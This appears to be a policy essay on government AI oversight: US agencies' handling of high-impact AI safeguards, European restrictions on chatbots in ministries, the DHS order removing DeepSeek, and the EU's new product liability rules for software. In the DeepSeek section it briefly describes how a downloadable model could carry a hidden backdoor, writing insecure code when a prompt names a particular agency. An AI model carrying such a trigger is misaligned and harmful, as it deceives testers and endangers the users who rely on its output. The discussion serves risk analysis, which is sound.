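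Much of this was already in M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memo, which M-25-21 replaced. The older memo had two labels. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, "safety-impacting" AI could affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, while "rights-impacting" AI affected civil rights, privacy or access to public services. The 2025 memo merged the two and left out the environment. The "principal basis" test was also in the 2024 memo. Just Security quotes it from the definition of rights-impacting AI and complains that Homeland Security was already reading it narrowly. Agencies therefore had two years to prepare for most of what fell due in April 2026.

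### Mobile Fortify, step by step

Mobile Fortify is a phone app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An agent photographs a person's face, or captures fingerprints without contact, and the app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. CBP's systems compare the data with government records and return possible matches, with biographical details. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems, lists 20 May 2025 as the app's first day of operation, less than seven weeks after OMB issued the memo.

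ICE first had to decide whether to label Mobile Fortify high-impact. Biometric identification by law enforcement is presumed to be high-impact, but ICE could have argued that the agent, not the app, decides whom to detain. DHS made that kind of argument for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that pulls information from records such as warrants to help officers find people. The department said ELITE's outputs were only "normalized address data" and not a principal basis for any decision or action. That reading seems lenient, since an address can determine whose door officers knock on. ICE did accept the label for Mobile Fortify. Across the department, 51 active uses were labeled high-impact in January 2026, and officials had kept the label off another 46 by arguing that it did not apply, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

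The department's chief AI officer could then have certified the app as a pilot, which would have spared ICE most of the work of complying. But the inventory listed the app as deployed, so the full set of practices applied.

The next safeguard was testing, but according to the inventory, ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models. CBP owns them and uses the Japanese company NEC as its vendor. Under the memo, that doesn't excuse ICE from testing. ICE could have photographed volunteers outdoors, at awkward angles and in bad light, and counted how often the app returned the wrong person.

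The agency would use the results in its impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the app reviews it, and another official signs to accept the risk. This signature is probably the most important step in the procedure. The reviewer's objections go into the file and to the official who signs, but the reviewer has no veto, so the app passes this step if the official signs anyway.

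ICE also needed trained operators, monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeal process for people whom the app misidentifies. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using the app, ICE listed the testing, assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeals as "in progress". It added that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) had complained two months earlier that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment for the app either, which is a separate requirement.

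That left ICE until 3 April to finish the steps, obtain a waiver or switch the app off. DHS published no update by then, and FedScoop still described the app as in use later that month. The public therefore could not tell whether ICE had completed the steps or was using the app without them.

### 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely.

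| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details, with all practices reported in place |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
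| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled one use; had not met all the requirements for its only deployed high-impact use |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

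The VA's result is the most impressive because the department uses so much AI in medicine, including to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. MeriTalk counted 138 deployed systems in the VA's first 2025 inventory, so the 90 were a large share of its working AI. The four withdrawals also show that the rule could make an agency stop using systems. Still, a completed field shows only that the VA reported a safeguard. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, found that the VA's 2025 inventory gave less detail about risks than its 2024 one. NASA's case is a warning against relying on an agency's assurances, because its spokesperson said its system had the proper guardrails while its own inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

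The Department of Energy and the EPA reduced their obligations by changing the labels on their AI systems. Energy's two systems were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory was using, and the EPA's was a records management system. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has a version dated 7 April, four days after the deadline, and another from May. These downgrades may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails for laboratory staff doesn't obviously make decisions about people. But the timing is awkward because the agencies changed the labels just as the original ones began to impose requirements.

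Waivers were rare. FedScoop described just one in use, for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that helps staff find lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department classed the tool as not high-impact and so needed no waiver. Waivers were probably rare because the alternatives were easier. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, while reclassifying a tool requires a single written explanation, and missing the deadline required no paperwork.

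A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept that as an excuse, because everybody had known the deadline for a year.

### Homeland Security and Justice since the deadline

The update DHS posted in July 2026 filled in most of the missing sections for its high-impact systems, which by then numbered more than 50. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the other changes, some of them improvements. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, reclassified a tool called Answer Engine as high-impact, although it listed an appeal process as "not applicable". ICE retired two tools, an AI screener of job applicants' CVs and the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five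 on how likely they were to abscond. ICE did not say whether the safeguards rule was the reason.

Other changes made the systems harder to check. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had already published. The memo requires agencies to publish a justification for such decisions, but this requirement was not enforced. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the practices, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which were all marked "in progress". It disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although its January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

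In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for transparency. DHS's new AI directive, which took effect in September, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions such as its ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and objected that the new waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026).

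The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven practices. Those conditions don't protect the surveillance ban, because M-25-21 doesn't list forbidden uses. If the chief AI officer lifts the department's own ban, only other laws would restrict such surveillance. This matters now because ICE awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people.

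The Department of Justice has published less. In January, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is part of the department, listed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the required practices for any of them. FedScoop found that unnamed vendors had built eight of the nine. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that other parts of the department were in a similar position, and that the department admitted leaving some information out of its inventory.

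Justice had still not posted an update in August, when the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with the 50 it had disclosed in January. Inventories are annual, and the bureau may have approved many of the extra uses since January. The bureau says they will appear in the next inventory, so the gap may not be the concealment that FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) suggests. The nine older systems are a bigger problem. Noyes said a review board tests every use, which may be true, but four months after the deadline Justice had published nothing to show that the nine met the rule.

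### A human in the loop, on paper

Most disagreements over labels concern the words "principal basis". In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, told agencies they were being too cautious. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's advice that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and analyse hiring data is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the review becomes the basis for the decision.

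This is a fair reading for a job announcement, but not for evaluating applicants. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and an AI tool ranks them. An official reads the top 50 files carefully and interviews ten people. For those 50, the official's judgement may be the basis of the decision. The other 1,950 were rejected because of the ranking, and nobody opened their files. Applied strictly, OPM's test would make this use high-impact, since no official reviewed the data on those 1,950 people. But a busy hiring office that reads "generally not high-impact" is unlikely to apply the test so strictly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the memo useful overall because it gives agencies clear instructions, but considered applicant evaluation its most striking problem.

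OPM's argument also depends on agencies having enough people to do the reviewing. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges, a good risk framework and continuous monitoring. Rojas was talking about IT work, not hiring or benefits, and a CBP adviser at the same event favoured keeping humans involved. But if reviewers elsewhere become as scarce as Rojas says, a system can become the principal basis for decisions without any change to the software, because officials who once read every file start approving whatever it recommends. The memo requires agencies to reassess high-impact systems after major changes, but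 sets no timetable for rechecking systems they have already classified as not high-impact.

The label can go wrong even at the VA, the department with the best record. The VA classes Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts medical notes, as high-impact. It did not give that label to VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chatbots it offers to staff. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found clinicians using the chatbots for much the same work. Of the 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas the chatbots write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

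Nobody knows whether this has harmed a patient. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5%. In 44% of those cases, the error could have affected diagnosis or treatment if no one had corrected it. The study didn't test the VA's tools, but its results are a reason to look for harm. The inspectors searched the VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA cannot tell which notes a chatbot helped to write. The department has agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, with a target date of April 2027, a year after the deadline for other agencies.

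A scheme that labels uses of AI works poorly for general-purpose tools, and the reporting rules make this worse. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have certain common uses of commercial AI without listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. If an agency never examines how its doctors use a chatbot, it may also leave that use out of its public list.

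The Small Business Administration (SBA) had no process for identifying high-impact uses when it reported in the spring that it had none, according to its inspector general's September advisory, which FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) covers. The agency was running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and in January it had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. The pilot was missing from its inventory. Managers told the inspectors that the system was not high-impact, even though it could flag a business owner's loan as fraudulent. The inspectors disagreed, and fraud detection is on OMB's presumed list. The pilot might have qualified for an exemption, but the agency would first have had to recognise that it needed one. The SBA accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations.

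### Who should decide on the label

The rule had some benefits. The VA has the majority of the government's high-impact uses, so its 90 completed entries probably cover most of the deployed systems that needed safeguards. A pause like New York's would have taken the colonoscopy tools away from VA doctors. The memo also gave inspectors a standard to apply. Its definition of high-impact AI allowed the watchdogs at the VA and the SBA to say that the agencies had a classification to reconsider, when otherwise they could only have expressed concern.

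The rule worked least well for the systems with the most power over people. DHS and Justice were late and published little, and DHS removed information that had been public. Letting an agency judge itself is most dangerous when an honest assessment could go against something the agency wants. Doctors have professional reasons to want a diagnostic tool tested, but an enforcement agency that likes its face-matching app may have to give it up after testing it.

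The government-wide figures are harder to interpret. Agencies reported 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% under the two older labels in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research projects. Almost none were high-impact, and without NASA the share would be nearer 14%. The fall is therefore weaker evidence that agencies are escaping the category than the 110 uses they presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

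Friedler would replace the test with the question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials could answer this more easily, and the rule would then cover the applicant rankings and the medical notes. It would also cover many harmless tools, such as a search box that a caseworker uses to find a file. Agencies that could not finish the paperwork for one or two systems would probably do it badly if they had to complete it for fifty.

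It would be better to keep the definition and change who applies it. A use on the presumed list could stay high-impact until someone outside the agency's management, such as its inspector general, agrees to remove that label. OMB is less suited to this because it also told agencies, in the same memo, to adopt AI faster. Inspectors general have limited staff, but across the whole government they would share 110 decisions a year, or about two a week.

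## Blocking AI tools in government offices: Ireland, the Netherlands and the US order on DeepSeek

The US safeguards depend on what an agency uses its AI for, so agencies end up arguing about how to classify each use. A government can avoid that argument by restricting a tool, or all of a supplier's products, regardless of use. Irish civil servants may not use generative AI until their department approves it, and Dutch central government placed a similar restriction on chatbots it had no contract for. In October 2026 the US made public an order removing the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from civilian federal agencies. A week later Sweden blocked ChatGPT and Claude on the computers of its Government Offices, which consist mainly of the ministries and the prime minister's office.

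### Off until a department approves

In *GenAI in the public sector*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells compares the Irish and Dutch rules and approves of both. Ireland's guidelines for public bodies, updated in May 2025, build on advice its National Cyber Security Centre gave in 2023. They recommend that departments restrict access to generative AI by default and allow a tool only as an exception.

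If a department's translators want a chatbot to draft letters in Irish, they have to write a business case showing why they need it, and the department has to approve it. Before anyone uses the tool, the department should also assess the risks (such as where the letters go once staff paste them in), adopt a policy on its use, and train staff to use it safely.

Ireland's recommendation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the tool, and the tool stays blocked if nobody justifies it. New York State's pause on biometrics in schools had the same default, but one late report there held up every school, while a slow Irish department holds up only its own staff. However, as with the US safeguards, a department that wants a tool also judges whether it is safe enough, and Ireland's recommendation is weaker than an order would be.

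By August 2026, Irish departments said that civil servants could use certain AI systems, but not to generate answers to journalists or to TDs, the members of the lower house (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). This is the departments' own account, and it would be hard for anyone to check that staff don't use AI for those answers. A network block can keep staff off an unapproved website, but it doesn't show whether an official used an approved assistant to summarise a file or to write the minister's reply. Departments that allow some tools therefore also need rules about how staff use them.

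The Dutch government restricted AI tools on legal grounds. In December 2024 the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management restated central government's provisional view that chatbots and image generators without a government contract "do not generally comply demonstrably with the relevant privacy and copyright legislation". Staff could not in principle use these tools where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user could show that they complied.

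A contract can deal with much of the privacy problem by forbidding the supplier to keep what staff type or to train new models on it. But an official who took the copyright objection seriously would have had to worry about the contracted tools as well, because a contract can't change which books and pictures the company used to train the model.

The Dutch text gave ChatGPT, Midjourney and Bard as examples, although Google had renamed Bard earlier that year. The outdated name did not matter because the rule covered a category of tools, whereas a rule that only listed names would have needed an update.

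### Sweden's block and the phones in people's pockets

Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026) reported on Friday 23 October that Swedish public radio had learned of the Swedish block from internal information. The block took effect the following Monday. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) gives the stated reason as security concerns over data processing.

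*Ευρωπαϊκή χώρα μπλοκάρει ChatGPT και Claude στους κυβερνητικούς υπολογιστές* (2026), an article on the Cypriot site Sigmalive that draws on Euronews, reports that a review earlier in the year found "problematic" uses of AI tools by staff at Sweden's transport agency. Officials worried that staff were entering sensitive information into services with no agreement on how to protect it, and that the companies might store it and train models on it. The Government Offices' head of digitalisation called this "shadow IT", the usual term for software that staff use without their employer's approval.

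Sweden's block on ChatGPT and Claude is only partial. Staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, which has passed a security review and is covered by an agreement with the government. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) reports that a limited number can also still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. So Sweden objected to staff using the models through an ordinary browser without an agreement, and did not conclude that the models themselves were unsafe. The tax agency and the National Board of Institutional Care have imposed similar restrictions, and the debt enforcement agency is considering one.

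An office can quickly impose a block like this and easily verify it, but only on its own network. Suppose 1,000 officials were using ChatGPT in a browser. After the block, 750 switch to Copilot, 100 give up on chatbots and 150 keep using ChatGPT on their own phones. Those 150 are still giving government information to a company that has no agreement to protect it. The office can no longer see them doing it, and its network logs show no ChatGPT traffic, so the block appears completely successful. Some of the 150 may be sharing more than before, because photographing a whole document is easier than retyping a paragraph.

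The Swedish review is decent evidence that unapproved use happens and that some of it is risky, but it came before the block, so it can't show whether the block helped. An office could find out with fairly little effort by comparing the fall in ChatGPT users with the rise in Copilot users, and by surveying staff anonymously before and after the block. In the example, the two numbers differ by 250 people, and the survey would show roughly how many of them had stopped and how many had moved to their phones.

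Sanchez-Graells, who calls the same habit "shadow AI", accepts that a general ban is hard to monitor and enforce. He still thinks banning the tools by default is useful because organisations that want generative AI must then assess it properly first. That seems right, provided the assessment leads to a tool people want to use. Sweden probably did more to protect its data by offering Copilot than by blocking the two websites, since officials with a good approved assistant have little reason to use another one on their phones.

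It is harder to say how much safer the approved tool is. After an internal review, the Government Offices strengthened Copilot's safeguards but would not say how, citing security. There are good reasons to keep such details secret, but officials could still publish what the agreement with Microsoft forbids.

### How the US removed DeepSeek

The American order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS ban on agencies' use of products from the Russian software company Kaspersky, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

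The act set up a council chaired by an OMB official, with members from seven parts of the executive branch, including the Departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce, according to the final rule on GovInfo. People inside or outside government can refer a supplier to the council. It reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation, and then DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

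DHS issued the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove from their systems DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems, private companies or individuals, although orders under the act can bind federal contractors and subcontractors, according to the interim rule on GovInfo.

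An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days to ask for an exception. It needs a "compelling justification", such as damage to a critical function, and should propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. This is stricter than the process for high-impact AI, where an agency can waive the safeguards for itself.

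DHS had already reached its conclusion about DeepSeek, so its order is not a moratorium like New York's, where officials paused facial recognition to study it. Nothing in the order's terms ties DeepSeek's return to a study or a date. Passing a test would not restore access either, because the main objection is to the Chinese state's legal powers over the company. This also explains why Sweden could solve its problem with OpenAI and Anthropic by routing staff through a vetted platform. A supplier can promise by contract not to read its customers' data, but that promise offers little protection if a government can override it.

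### Three ways to run the same model

DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access companies' systems. DeepSeek's own service collects personal details and may track users, and prompts from officials could become "actionable intelligence" for Beijing. Security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

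How good these grounds are depends on how DeepSeek reaches the agency.

| Route | Where the prompts go | Grounds that apply |
|---|---|---|
| An official opens DeepSeek's own app | Servers in China | All of them |
| A contractor's product sends requests to DeepSeek | Servers in China | Access to data, and possible flaws in the model |
| A contractor downloads the model and runs it on American computers | The contractor's computers | Possible flaws in the model |

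The third route exists because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. When a contractor runs one on its own computers, prompts stay with the contractor unless some other part of the software leaks them, so most of DHS's argument no longer applies. The remaining worry, that the model has a hidden flaw, is plausible. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular agency, and testers who never mentioned that agency would miss it. But saying that a model "may contain" a flaw doesn't establish that it does, and the vulnerabilities in the iPhone app don't show that the models themselves are flawed.

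The order is therefore well supported for DeepSeek's own service but much less so for downloaded models, where it is a precaution. That precaution may still be reasonable if contractors can switch to another model cheaply.

China's foreign ministry accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security". That complaint has some force against the third route but little against the first. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over similar concerns about data, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Sweden is cautious about American suppliers too. In September, US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of output from American models to train their own. The DHS order, written six weeks earlier, does not rely on that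 accusation.

### What outsiders can check

Much of the case can be checked. DHS cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, which anyone can read, and tests of the app, which another laboratory can repeat. DHS did better than the Director of National Intelligence, whose 2025 order against the software company Acronis was the first under the act. That order included no justification, as Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* points out.

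Outsiders can't assess the evidence that isn't public. DHS says it reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the council may use non-public information. If that evidence included a real backdoor in a downloadable model, the third route would look quite different. Suppliers have few ways to fight an order once DHS has issued it. This matters to American firms too, because a federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of the same act when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

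Nagle (2026) noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the order itself was also out of public view for almost three months. DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days for exceptions. If they began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies had the July memo and could act on it, but a small firm whose product used DeepSeek might have learned of the order only after its customer could no longer ask for an exception.

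The federal government was not especially quick either. DeepSeek's chatbot drew attention in early 2025, and by mid-February the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had responded, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Some federal bodies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, banned it from their own devices before DHS acted, as The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports. The order covering all civilian agencies came about seventeen months after the first states acted. A council of seven bodies takes longer to decide than a governor acting alone, though it may also examine the case more carefully.

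### Models inside other products

DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks until they finish removing DeepSeek. This should detect an official opening DeepSeek's website at work, but it won't detect a contractor running a downloaded copy, because the agency's computers connect only to the contractor. Monitoring therefore works best where the grounds for the ban are strongest. For other uses, agencies have to rely on what suppliers tell them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls these third-party uses a major tracking challenge.

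The supplier may not know the answer either. Suppose a firm sells an agency a tool that sorts public comments. The firm licensed the tool's language model from another company, which trained it partly on answers written by DeepSeek. The finished model contains none of DeepSeek's code or weights (the numbers that training produces), and it sends nothing to China. It is unclear whether somebody "developed" it "using DeepSeek implementations". A cautious lawyer would tell the firm to replace the model, but a less cautious firm would not seek legal advice.

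Ireland's default has a similar gap. It restricts access to generative AI tools, but an update may add an AI assistant to a word processor or case management system that a department already owns. The department then gets the assistant without anyone requesting access or writing a business case. Sanchez-Graells calls this "AI creep".

The obvious remedy is to make suppliers declare the AI in their products. The UK Cabinet Office suggested this in a 2024 procurement note, which warned that AI was becoming common in services not sold as AI. Sanchez-Graells thought the note's sample question too weak, because it asked about AI "for information only" when the answer ought to affect who wins the contract. He also said contracts already in force may be the bigger problem. A declaration at purchase would miss AI added later, as in the word processor's update, so the duty has to continue for the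 life of the contract. Suppliers should also have to name each model and its maker, because an agency that knows only that a product "uses AI" can't tell whether it has a DeepSeek model to remove.

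## The EU makes software a product under liability law

Restrictions on government use of AI do little for someone harmed by an app on her own phone. She may be able to rely on strict liability for defective products, which the EU introduced across its member states in 1985 with ordinary goods in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and states that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026.

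This extends existing law by amending it, since the basic rule has survived. The injured person still starts with the burden of proof, but the new law gives her ways to get evidence from the company and, in some circumstances, shifts the burden to the company. The EU also planned a second law for people whose claims depend on showing fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### What counts as a product

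The 1985 law covered movable goods and electricity. A car was plainly a product, along with the software inside it, but it was less clear whether a program that people download or use over the internet was one. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes the old dispute over whether software was a product at all. Software companies could argue that it wasn't, which could end a case before anyone examined the defect.

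Article 4 lists software as a product, whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component. American courts are still deciding case by case whether a chatbot is a product.

Information is still not a product under the directive, whose recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) give the content of e-books and media files as examples. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to clean his bathroom with bleach and vinegar, and the fumes injure him. The company could argue that bad information hurt him, as if he had read the tip in an e-book. The man seems to have the better argument, because a program composed the advice for him and, according to the recitals, software can cause damage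 "through its execution". But the directive doesn't mention chatbots' answers, so a court will have to decide.

### Whom the victim can sue

Suppose a pharmacy chain sells a health app under its own name. A software firm built the app, which relies on another company's language model. Under Article 8, an injured patient can sue the software firm as the app's manufacturer. She can also sue the chain, which counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the app. She can sue the model's developer too if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. Any liable company may have to pay her in full and then recover a share from the others.

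If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A shop, and sometimes an online marketplace, may have to pay if it can't name a responsible EU firm or its own supplier within a month.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. That probably includes a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model into a therapy app, since this changes the model's purpose and creates new risks. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. That will be hard because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, a fine-tuned model doesn't separate cleanly into old and new parts.

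EU product liability law mostly doesn't apply to deployers. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser is still responsible under ordinary law for mistakes in the letters, but using ChatGPT doesn't make her its manufacturer.

### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, taking into account how people will foreseeably use the product and who they are. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't defeat a claim.

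The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, "a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a company can't defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the system to do what it did.

A manufacturer remains responsible for its software as long as it can send updates. If a company fails to patch a known security hole and an attacker uses it to wipe a customer's family photos, the company can be liable even if the software was safe when she bought it. The directive creates no general duty to supply updates, and a customer who carelessly ignores one may lose some or all of her compensation. A better new version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, which matters for AI companies because they release better models every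 few months.

A judge can't tell from any of this how many mistakes the public has to accept. An app that recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses may still do better than a tired doctor. A court could compare the app with doctors, rival apps or the company's advertising, and the answer could easily depend on which comparison it chose.

Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter a good deal for companion chatbots. Only people, not companies, can claim, and the law excludes property they use exclusively for work and any data they use professionally. The old €500 deduction for property damage disappears, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes in its entries on Austria and Croatia.

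### Getting the evidence, and doing without it

The claimant's biggest problem is that the company has the evidence. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by letting only a few people see a document. The judge can also require the company to present technical material in a form others can understand. This is a big change in countries where courts rarely order disclosure.

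Countries are already applying this rule differently. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's covers only how a company presents evidence it already has. A Danish claimant might therefore get a table of every complaint about an app, while a Finnish claimant might get the raw emails.

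Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect or a causal link in certain conditions.

| What the court presumes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Defect | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence |
| Defect | The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage |
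| Causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The one about safety rules is also weaker than it looks for now. Claimants could naturally rely on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include automatic record-keeping, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties for standalone systems until 2 December 2027.

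The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult will probably matter most for AI. The recitals name machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify the presumption. A claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI works. She needs to show only that a defect is likely, whereas many national courts usually demand a high degree of probability.

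### Defences

The company has to prove any defence it raises under Article 11. It can show that it never put the product on the market, or that complying with the law caused the defect. It can also show that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but this defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under the company's control. This makes the defence little use to a company that runs its AI in the cloud.

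The *development risk defence* could be more useful to AI companies. It protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't plead its own ignorance. A developer might still argue that no known method could have found the one strange request that made its model misbehave. The claimant could reply that an ordinary user found it by accident. That reply is strong if the request was ordinary, but weaker if the failure needed a combination of words that no tester would try.

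Countries may drop this defence, subject to conditions. Finland does without it now and plans to continue, while Germany, Croatia and several others keep it. No country may let a company exclude or cap its liability by contract. A claimant has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

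### One overdose under both laws

In a hypothetical case, Ana lives in Zagreb and takes a blood thinner. Too little of the drug lets clots form and too much causes bleeding, so she tests her blood at home every week and types the result into an app. An AI model on the company's servers calculates the dose that the app recommends. The company launched the app in January 2027 and replaced the model in March. In April the app recommends doubling her dose, and a week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. She loses €6,000 in wages and pays €2,000 for treatment.

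Under the old rules, the company would first have denied that an app is a product. If the judge had agreed, Ana would have had to show negligence or a breach of contract. If the judge had disagreed, she would still have had to prove the defect. The test results and logs were on the company's servers, and the 1985 law had no rule on disclosure. Her expert could have examined only the current version, which the company might already have repaired. Even if she had proved the defect, the company could have argued that the March model introduced it after the app went on the market.

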